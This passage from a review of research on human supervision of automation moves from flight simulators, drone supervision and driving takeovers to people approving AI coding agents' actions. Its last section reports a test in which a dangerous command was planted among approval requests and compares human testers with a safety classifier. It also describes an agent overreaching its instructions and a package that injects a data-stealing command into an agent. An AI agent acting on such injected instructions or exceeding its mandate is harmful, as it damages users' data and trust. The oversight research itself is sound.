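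Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to the situation of someone overseeing an agent that hardly ever errs. Most people caught the failure when monitoring was their only task. When they also had to manage the joystick and the fuel, only about half caught it, and they were less likely to catch it if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A single failure gives just one observation per person, so we can learn little about individuals from the experiment, but it shows that complacency can occur without artificially frequent failures.

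In a 2010 review of this literature, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Experience is therefore unlikely to protect a developer much, though it may help them recognise a bad command once they read it.

Automating one task helps people perform better on competing work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots steered more accurately when a computer took over finding and identifying targets. Someone who closely watches the automated task gives up some of this gain.

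### Whether checking seldom is a mistake

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all continuously. They should check each one according to how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do, so a very reliable machine needs only an occasional look. Even a perfectly rational observer will therefore miss some failures. In the flight simulator, a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only about a third of faults that last ten seconds. Moray argued that to show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often people should look, then show that they looked less often than that.

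A developer can be right to ignore most of an agent's actions and still be badly wrong to ignore a few of them. If a check takes one minute, one step in a hundred is wrong, and catching a wrong step saves half an hour of repairs, then each check saves only 18 seconds on average, and skipping it is sensible. If the wrong step would instead destroy data that took 100 hours to collect, the same check saves an hour on average.

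Part of Moray's objection applies to the 1992 experiment. Some of the apparent complacency may have been participants following instructions, because the experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. However, the experimenters also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants had little reason to worry about missing a fault, because it corrected itself after ten seconds.

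But both groups had the same instructions, and the one that caught more failures did no worse at steering or managing fuel. The constant-reliability group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without measurably hurting its other work. Its failure to do so is hard to explain as a rational division of attention, unless the extra watching took effort that the scores didn't measure.

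To address the objection, later researchers recorded what people looked at as well as what they missed. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) counted the readings that participants opened before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault. Participants tended to open too few to verify the diagnosis, but those who had seen the computer fail during training checked more. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that monitoring worsened as the automation became more reliable. Other studies have found that people can adjust their monitoring to the quality of an alarm or aid, so over-reliance is common but not inevitable.

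Starting from Bainbridge, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that her field too often treats variation in people's performance as a defect to remove, even though few of the field's solutions would work if people couldn't adapt. An overseer who checks some steps and ignores others may be using judgement that a uniform rule would suppress. Whether that judgement is good depends on what the overseer knows about the agent's errors, and an overseer learns little about the errors that matter most from a long run of successes.

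The remedy depends on why overseers skip checks. Telling them to be more careful makes sense only if they are careless. If they skip checks because checks rarely find a mistake, it would be more useful to make each check quicker, or to direct checks to the steps where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Recovering after the automation fails

The out-of-the-loop problem arises when an overseer has noticed a failure and has to deal with it. Drivers face it when a car gives them only seconds to take back control, but it also occurs when people have much longer to think.

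Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, an early kind of AI program, helped make the decisions. They varied the system's share of the decisions from none to all, then made it fail. People who had relied on full automation knew less about the situation and took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more of the decisions lost less of this awareness. All participants could see the relevant information, so Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from working with information to passively receiving it. This suggests that a detailed activity log may not be enough to keep an overseer informed.

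In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, 30 people took part in a simulation with several levels of automation. Their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Participants had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation when the computer chose between options, so handing a decision to the computer does not always reduce a person's understanding.

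Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more of the work and as it moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing actions and carrying them out. In a review of automation that changes its level during use, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the result as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. The losses were most likely once systems moved from analysing information to choosing actions, and coding agents both choose actions and carry them out.

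The usual explanation is that automation frees people's attention and they turn it to other things. They then have little awareness of the automated task when the automation fails, and their workload jumps as they try to catch up. More automation may still be better overall if failures are rare enough, or easy enough to repair, that the daily gains outweigh the occasional loss.

In one of two experiments that the NRC describes and that resemble approval settings in coding agents, Lorenz and colleagues (2001) gave students a fault-management system that worked in one of three ways. It guided them in finding a fault, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, or carried out the repair itself unless they objected within 45 seconds. The system failed in 10% of trials. Students coped with those failures more consistently when they had been diagnosing faults themselves with its guidance than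 when it had been recommending repairs or carrying them out unless they objected.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. At one level of automation, the computer diagnosed a fault and the participant made the repair by hand. At the highest level, the computer made the repair once the participant approved it. Participants followed about half of the wrong diagnoses, and this rate was about the same at every level. The researchers attributed these errors to less careful cross-checking.

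People who carried out the computer's plan by hand fell for its mistakes about as often as those who only approved it. Physical involvement does not seem to help much if the person accepts the computer's account of the problem. This matters for checkpoint design because a developer can spend ten minutes following an agent's instructions without asking whether the agent is right.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

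*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) directly tested Bainbridge's suggestion of a short hands-on period. Its experiment is among those that most closely resemble a long agent session with an occasional checkpoint that requires real work.

Participants used the flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been supervising the computer poorly took over. In the control groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

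All the groups caught few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. Two groups then worked manually for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures in the blocks of automation that followed. Those blocks lasted 40 minutes in total, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for hours.

The NRC puts the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, an overseer who had been catching three failures in ten would then catch five. That is a large improvement for ten minutes' work, but half the failures would still go undetected. The NRC found no other specific test of the idea and calls the support for it "quite limited".

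The experiment also doesn't show why taking the gauges back helped. It may have refreshed people's knowledge of what a fault looked like, or interrupted the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone message did. It may also have helped because people saw many more faults, since a person working by hand has to deal with all of them, not just those the computer misses. If faults came as often as in the 1992 experiment, ten minutes of manual work contained 16. Someone watching a computer that caught 14 of every 16 would need 80 minutes to have to deal with that many. The control groups had no other kind of interruption and no extra faults, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

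These two explanations suggest different checkpoints for someone supervising an agent. If familiarity with the work matters, the developer should do part of the task unaided, such as tracing a bug or writing one of the database queries. If the number of faults matters, planting errors for the developer to find might work as well and take less time. An ordinary permission prompt provides neither practice at the task nor extra faults to find, and the life-support experiment suggests that following the agent's own diagnosis would be a poor substitute for investigating the problem independently.

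Ten minutes of manual work in every ninety is also a lot of time. At that rate, a developer would spend 20 minutes of a three-hour session doing work by hand that the agent could finish sooner. Returning the work only to people who monitor poorly reduces the total time, and this version of the experiment also succeeded. However, it requires measuring how well each person monitors, which is easy in a simulator with scripted faults and much harder in ordinary use.

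Switching between manual and automatic work can itself be disruptive. In an experiment that the NRC cites, students playing Tetris lost their train of thought when the level of assistance changed in either direction. But in another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, reported in 1992, people alternated four times between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes of automation, and their manual performance showed no lasting harm. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget much about a simple task, so this result is weak evidence about a developer who returns after ninety minutes. When asked afterwards about small irregularities in the automated task, the participants reported noticing only 25% to 50% of them, depending on which task was automated.

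In the more recent *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that automation that adjusts itself to the person reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance and safety. But most of the experiments that the NRC reviewed gave people more automation when they were struggling. Researchers have done much less testing of the opposite intervention, taking automation away from someone who has too little to do.

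Some engineers have adopted the principle anyway. When the NRC visited the reactor company NuScale in 2016, NuScale's designers had divided the automated start-up of a reactor into several sequences. At the end of each, operators were to verify that it had gone correctly and then start the next one themselves. The checkpoints therefore came when operators had a finished stage to inspect, rather than at fixed times. The company also planned to have operators do some automated tasks by hand occasionally, to preserve their skills. The plant didn't exist yet, so these plans show only what experienced designers thought sensible.

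### Four hours with little to do

Drone crews often have too little to do, unlike participants in the flight-simulator experiments, who were kept busy with other duties. According to MIT News, a shift supervising a Predator drone can last up to 12 hours, and the operator spends most of it watching and waiting. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe such missions as often monotonous and cite a simulated drone task in which detection fell over time, much as it does in simpler laboratory monitoring tasks.

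In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own movements, sometimes imperfectly, and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Of the simulator studies described here, this one has the timing most like that of a long agent session with few approvals.

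In a four-hour simulator study, participants were distracted almost half the time. They became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on, but they generally reacted faster to system events. People can evidently respond promptly to a message without following the work between messages.

The best performer was fully or partially attentive for most of the session. The second best scored only 1% lower but was distracted for almost a third of the session, or about 45% of it according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory. This person looked away and came back at regular intervals, often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. Continuous attention therefore wasn't necessary for a good score, and periodic checking seems a more realistic goal for an overseer. It is less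 certain that the pattern of checking produced the good scores, because participants chose their own patterns and the most capable may have been able to perform well despite more distraction.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to produce the second-best performer's habit in other people. Nine students each supervised four vehicles for four hours on two days, with laptops, books and snacks within reach. On one day, they heard chimes through their headphones, meant to prompt them to look at the screen, at a rate that rose and fell in cycles.

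Overall, scores were slightly but not significantly lower with the chimes. Some participants found them confusing, because a chime would sound as a reminder to pay attention when they had already been doing so for some time. The most distracted participant seemed to follow the rhythm, but his results were mixed, and one person's results are weak evidence. He scored above the group's average on the day with chimes and below it on the other day, but his own score was lower with chimes.

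These students were also unusually attentive. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study. They scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card. There was little distraction for the chimes to reduce, so the experiment doesn't rule out that reminders could help people whose attention drifts. It suggests that a reminder should depend on what the person is doing and preferably give them something specific to look at.

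### One person and four agents

Overseers can fill the quiet periods by running several agents at once. Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The fan-out, the largest number of machines the person can keep working acceptably, is

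fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

The added 1 is the machine that the person is attending to while the others run.

For example, a developer might run four coding agents, each of which can work for 12 minutes before it needs 3 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5, so four agents are manageable. Each agent needs 3 minutes out of every 15, so all four take 12 minutes, or 80% of the developer's time.

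But 3 minutes may only be enough to read and answer the question. If the developer also needs 2 minutes to remember what that agent was doing, interaction time rises to 5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 3.4. A round of all four agents now takes 20 minutes, but each agent needs attention again after 17. So in each round, every agent either waits 3 minutes or runs for 3 minutes past the point where someone should have checked it. The developer has no slack left, and the easiest way to regain some is to cut into the 2 minutes of remembering and answer without recalling the context.

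Real agents also need attention at irregular times. Two may need it in the same minute and none in the next ten, so even the developer with a fan-out of 5 will sometimes keep an agent waiting.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats neglect time as known. A robot stuck in a corner visibly stops making progress, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work at full speed. The developer will then believe its neglect time is long because nothing has interrupted them. The flight-simulator experiments suggest a run of good results will strengthen that belief.

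The vehicle study by Mkrtchyan and colleagues shows how much the formula can overestimate the number of vehicles one person can supervise. With four vehicles, required tasks took up 2.1% of participants' time, or about five minutes in four hours. If only those tasks counted as interaction, the limit would be about 190 vehicles. Participants actually spent 14.6% of their time operating the system, seven times what it required, because they kept adding tasks of their own, such as changing a search area. Counting all of that time lowers the limit to about 27 vehicles, but it still excludes time spent just watching, so an operator with 27 vehicles would have no time to watch any of them.

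## Driving studies of people asked to take back control

A driver in a partly automated car supervises only one machine, but may have just seconds to correct it. Researchers have timed takeovers, the moments when the driver must resume control, in well over a hundred experiments.

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). Most of the research concerns Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. A developer who follows an agent's live output is roughly like a Level 2 driver, while one who does other work until an approval request arrives is closer to a Level 3 driver.

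### How quickly drivers respond

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no watching. The drivers did a distracting visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, just as a tone and an icon signaled them to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven.

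Drivers with five seconds to take over began to brake after 2.1 seconds on average and to steer after 2.3. Those with seven seconds waited longer, 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. The quicker responses were generally worse. Drivers with less time checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them came to a full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

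A comparison group drove the same road by hand and got no warning. They manoeuvred much more gently than the drivers who had been using automation. Their peak accelerations averaged 0.29 g when the wreck appeared five seconds ahead and 0.18 g when it appeared seven seconds ahead, compared with 0.69 g and 0.58 g for the automation group.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time, from the request or hazard to the driver's first action, was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. The table gives the differences they found when experimenters varied one condition within a study.

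| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Car issues a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
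| Driver has already taken over once | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time, but this isn't necessarily a sign of poor performance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can act from how fast they think they need to. Drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time, for example by improving the car's sensors, and not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself.

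Averages also hide the most dangerous cases, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash and studies usually left out anyone who never responded. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't examine how long the automation had been driving before people were asked to take over, because many studies didn't report it. Their analysis therefore can't show whether people take over more slowly after two hours than after ten minutes.

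### Taking control before understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is happening outside. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, measured both what drivers did and where they looked. Thirty Volvo employees sat in a car on public roads that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a second driver hidden in the back. Each received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes of automated driving.

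All the drivers switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but they looked away from the road more than in ordinary driving until 15 seconds after the request. For 72% of requests, they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. About 5% switched the automation off without first looking ahead. These last responses would count as successes if judged only by takeover time.

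Pipkorn also questions how much of the poor driving in simulators comes from automation itself. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the request to take back control came at the same time as the hazard. Drivers who had been using automation had to leave their task and put their hands on the wheel, while the comparison group already had their hands on it. Some of the difference in driving may reflect the time needed to get ready.

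To separate the two, Pipkorn ran test-track experiments in which the request came before the hazard appeared. In one, 17 drivers went through simulated roadworks about as well after automated driving as after driving by hand, and a longer period of automation made little difference. In another, an obstacle blocked the lane after 30 minutes, and the request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach it. Nobody crashed, and drivers with the longer warning generally began braking earlier, even before the obstacle came into view.

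The need to get ready may not fully explain why drivers do worse after taking back control. In Gold and colleagues' study, one group was asked to take over seven seconds before reaching a wreck, while a group driving manually saw it five seconds ahead. The first group had more time left when they began to act, but they still manoeuvred more violently. The manual group had only five usable participants, though. Pipkorn's results come from physical cars, whereas all but five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used simulators. An early, clear request probably prevents much of the harm that simulator studies found, at least after automated drives of up to half an hour.

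### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

Drivers did much worse with the same kind of obstacle when they were supposed to supervise the car throughout and got no takeover request. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes on a test track. The car ahead then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a rubbish bag, and the automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

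These drivers knew they were responsible. The experimenters had explained the car's limits in advance, including that it might not handle objects in the lane. Reminders during the drive also kept their eyes on the road.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of the same 76 drivers. Having to keep their hands on the wheel did not help drivers avoid a crash. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Crashing was linked to trust in the car. All 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to handle the obstacle, as did 25 drivers who avoided it. None of the other 30 drivers crashed.

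The timing suggests that many drivers noticed the obstacle but waited for the car to deal with it. They could glimpse it from a crest about 11 seconds away, before the car ahead hid it again. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically seven or eight seconds before reaching the obstacle. But those with high trust typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Of the drivers who crashed, about half never steered, and nearly all said they had expected the car to act.

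Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that expectations changed how much evidence drivers needed before intervening. An obstacle looks larger as a car approaches it, and someone who expects the car to brake will wait for it to look larger before stepping in. In signal detection terms, these drivers may have had a stricter criterion for intervening. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on timing, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just crashed may have reported more trust to explain the crash.

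A monitor that checked only gaze and hand position in the last seconds would have rated many of these drivers as ready to act. Similarly, a record that a developer opened a diff or left an approval request on screen for 20 seconds shows that they could have read the material, but not that they understood it or thought they were responsible for stopping the action.

Where people look over a whole session may be more informative. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had given the road little visual attention. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders were also more likely to crash. A monitoring system might therefore identify some people at risk well before an emergency, even if it can't detect whether they understand the emergency.

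The obstacle was avoidable, since nobody crashed when Pipkorn tested a similar event with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves steering to the driver. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) offers one reason steering may matter. When people steer, they use what they see to guide their hands, and automated steering breaks that connection. The paper cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead more often but drove less steadily after taking over.

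Drivers whom Pipkorn allowed to look away and then called back in good time also avoided the obstacle. This counts against the view that more automation always leaves people less able to step in. A clear request seems to have made it clear who had to act, which half an hour of nominal supervision had not done, but the request has to come early enough for the driver to respond.

### How drivers adapt over weeks

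The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab studied people who used partial automation for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that ten drivers of a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were at first little or no more disengaged with automation than without it. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video.

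Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel. This measure doesn't detect when drivers watch the road while thinking about something else. The 17-fold increase may also reflect a small absolute change if drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel at the start.

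In a follow-up with 29 drivers, two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders and lane-centring software, was distracted more than 30% of the time, with little difference between the two halves. The researchers had also changed whom they recruited, so they couldn't tell how much the updates mattered. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and handled electronics more with Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted.

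### Learning to satisfy a reminder

An attention reminder gives a supervisor a small task at intervals, much as an approval request does. In the other study that IIHS describes, 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At that time, Autopilot monitored attention by sensing slight turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message, then added louder and more conspicuous alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

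The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came when they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned when they needed to respond. They also spent more time looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would have concluded that supervision was improving.

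David Harkey, IIHS's president, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show that reminders made people less attentive. Reminders did change behaviour, and on Victor and colleagues' test track, reminders based on gaze kept people looking at the road. But people seem to learn the particular action that satisfies a reminder, whether or not it helps them supervise.

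Developers who approve prompts from habit may have learned the habit in the same way. Fewer prompts would give them less practice, but wouldn't prevent the habit if the same key always dismissed the prompt. Replacing the keypress with a check that the developer is looking at the screen wouldn't be enough either, because a developer could look at an error and still fail to stop it, like the drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it.

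### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and its operator was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

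The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded its record of her movements each time the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid stopping for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over.

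About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

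The operator had completed a three-week training programme and had driven the route 73 times with the automation on. Uber's training included dummies that crossed the road as pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of experience as factors. It attributed her prolonged distraction to automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective way to counter it.

Uber had also removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in each car to record unusual events. Uber then gave that task to the driver so that it could run more cars. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Cameras in the cars filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

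Those reviews found 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber chose most recordings in response to reports, so the number doesn't measure how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, so her clean disciplinary record was weak evidence that she had been watching the road.

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and restored Volvo's emergency braking. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB wrote that the second operator and the cameras began to address the problem, but its report doesn't include a test of how well they worked.

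The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing causes. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) argues that anyone assigning blame should consider what the person could realistically have done. Long supervision makes it harder to respond, and an emergency may not leave time to regain awareness. This argument is more persuasive as a criticism of Uber's design, which withheld braking and relied on one person to react in the last second, than as a defence of watching television at the wheel.

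### When the agent can wait

A developer who returns to answer an approval request has to catch up before deciding, as a driver does when asked to take back control. The driver can see most of the relevant situation through the windscreen, but the developer may have to reconstruct it from earlier commands and changed files.

The main difference from driving is that the agent can usually wait. A driver who needs 15 seconds to take back control may hit something after seven. A developer who spends ten minutes finding out why the agent wants to delete a table usually delays the project by only that long, whereas approving the deletion hastily could lose the data. Minimising response time would therefore be a poor goal for most approval requests, and approving actions automatically when a countdown ends would add a danger that the agent's work doesn't normally have.

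Removing the deadline for approvals should help, if the driving results carry over. Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, and in Gold and colleagues' experiment their responses also improved. But driving experiments don't test the temptation to answer quickly and get back to other work. A driver who has to take over can't safely go on with another task, while a developer can as soon as they approve the request, so they have a reason to hurry even without a deadline.

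The prompt may also draw attention to the wrong place. The drivers in Pipkorn's study looked at the instrument panel because the request appeared there, although the hazards were outside. Similarly, an approval request that shows only the next command may keep a developer's attention on the command's wording when the mistake is a decision the agent made 40 minutes earlier. A short account of what led to the request would help if the developer can check it against the files.

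Pipkorn suggests that a car could wait to hand over control until the driver has looked at the road. An agent could likewise disable the approval button until the developer has opened the relevant change. The Tesla study suggests that some people would soon learn to open the change and close it without reading it. It might be better for the agent to ask a question that the developer can answer only after reading, such as how many customer records the command will delete. Answering would take more effort, so these questions would make most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

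The developer is under time pressure again after noticing a mistake that the agent hasn't asked about. If the agent is already deleting files, a few seconds may matter. The developer may also hesitate because, like Victor and colleagues' drivers, they expect the software to stop itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, someone who sees an alarming command might assume that the classifier has already checked it and found it safe.

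Auto mode also combines features of two levels of driving automation. As in Level 3, the developer can work on something else until a prompt appears, but as in Level 2, the developer is still responsible for mistakes that the classifier misses. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (2023) lists confusion about which mode a car is in, and misunderstanding what it can do, as common problems with automated driving. Developers who switch between manual approval and auto mode could make a similar mistake and wait for a prompt in a session where most actions no longer produce one.

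## Experiments with people approving AI agents' actions

Experiments on people overseeing AI agents are new and few. In the largest, which Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers inserted a dangerous command into a series of ordinary approval requests and recorded whether each participant refused it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

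The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that they had refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
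| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. This is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would have stopped alone, and the gain required a person to answer every request in every session.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They would have been expected to refuse about 16 if those commands had been no harder for people to catch than the rest, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. People and the classifier apparently have trouble with some of the same commands, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall catch rate suggests. Testers might have read doubtful requests more carefully if they had seen only a few, but the study didn't test this.

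The 13.6% may understate how often developers would stop such a command in their own work. The testers had no data to lose, and someone in a throwaway environment may reasonably think that even a mass deletion doesn't matter. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can look innocent. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals data. A developer reading that command would probably see nothing wrong with it, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

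Anthropic reported the experiment when announcing that auto mode would become the default setting, so it had an interest in the result. However, a vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and the testers would still have done worse than the classifier if they had caught five times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Without those figures, readers also can't tell whether the testers missed dangerous commands because of poor judgement, a high threshold for refusing, or a lack of attention.

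### After fifty requests

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. This looks like habituation, and it is the closest thing yet to a direct measurement of overseers getting worse during an agent's session.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The comparison therefore depends on how the researchers chose when to make the swap. Anthropic writes only that it came "partway through each session" and does not say whether the researchers chose the position at random.

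Suppose the swap came 30 minutes into every session. By then, a tester who reads each request might have answered 20, and one who approves them immediately might have answered 60. If the careful testers refused 17% of dangerous commands throughout and the hasty ones refused 5%, the results would show exactly the reported fall, even though no one's attention had changed.

Random placement would only partly solve the problem. If some sessions had 30 requests and others had 100, only testers with long sessions could see the dangerous command after the fiftieth request, and those testers may differ from the others. A better experiment would give every tester the same number of requests, say 80, and place the dangerous one at random. Habituation is still a likely cause of at least part of the decline, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

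Most of the failures would have happened even without the decline. If all 1,053 testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. Testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, or they may never have thought of the requests as their responsibility. Either way, asking less often within a session would have prevented few of these misses unless it also changed how people treated each request.

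Anthropic also measured the decline by number of requests rather than by hours. By that count, a developer who gets three requests in three hours would stay in the early group the whole time. But the testers in that group had only recently started and had been answering requests regularly, while the developer may be returning to the work after an hour away. The 17% figure therefore can't be used to predict results for sessions with rare requests.

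### Fewer requests without better decisions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared approval designs that differ in how often they prompt the user. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those instructions.

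Some participants had to allow or deny every action. For others, a model let eight of the required actions run and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that overreached. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Overreaching share of requests | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent, including writing rules |
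|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 60% | 142 s |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 70% | 54% | 120 s |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 52% | 40% | 129 s |

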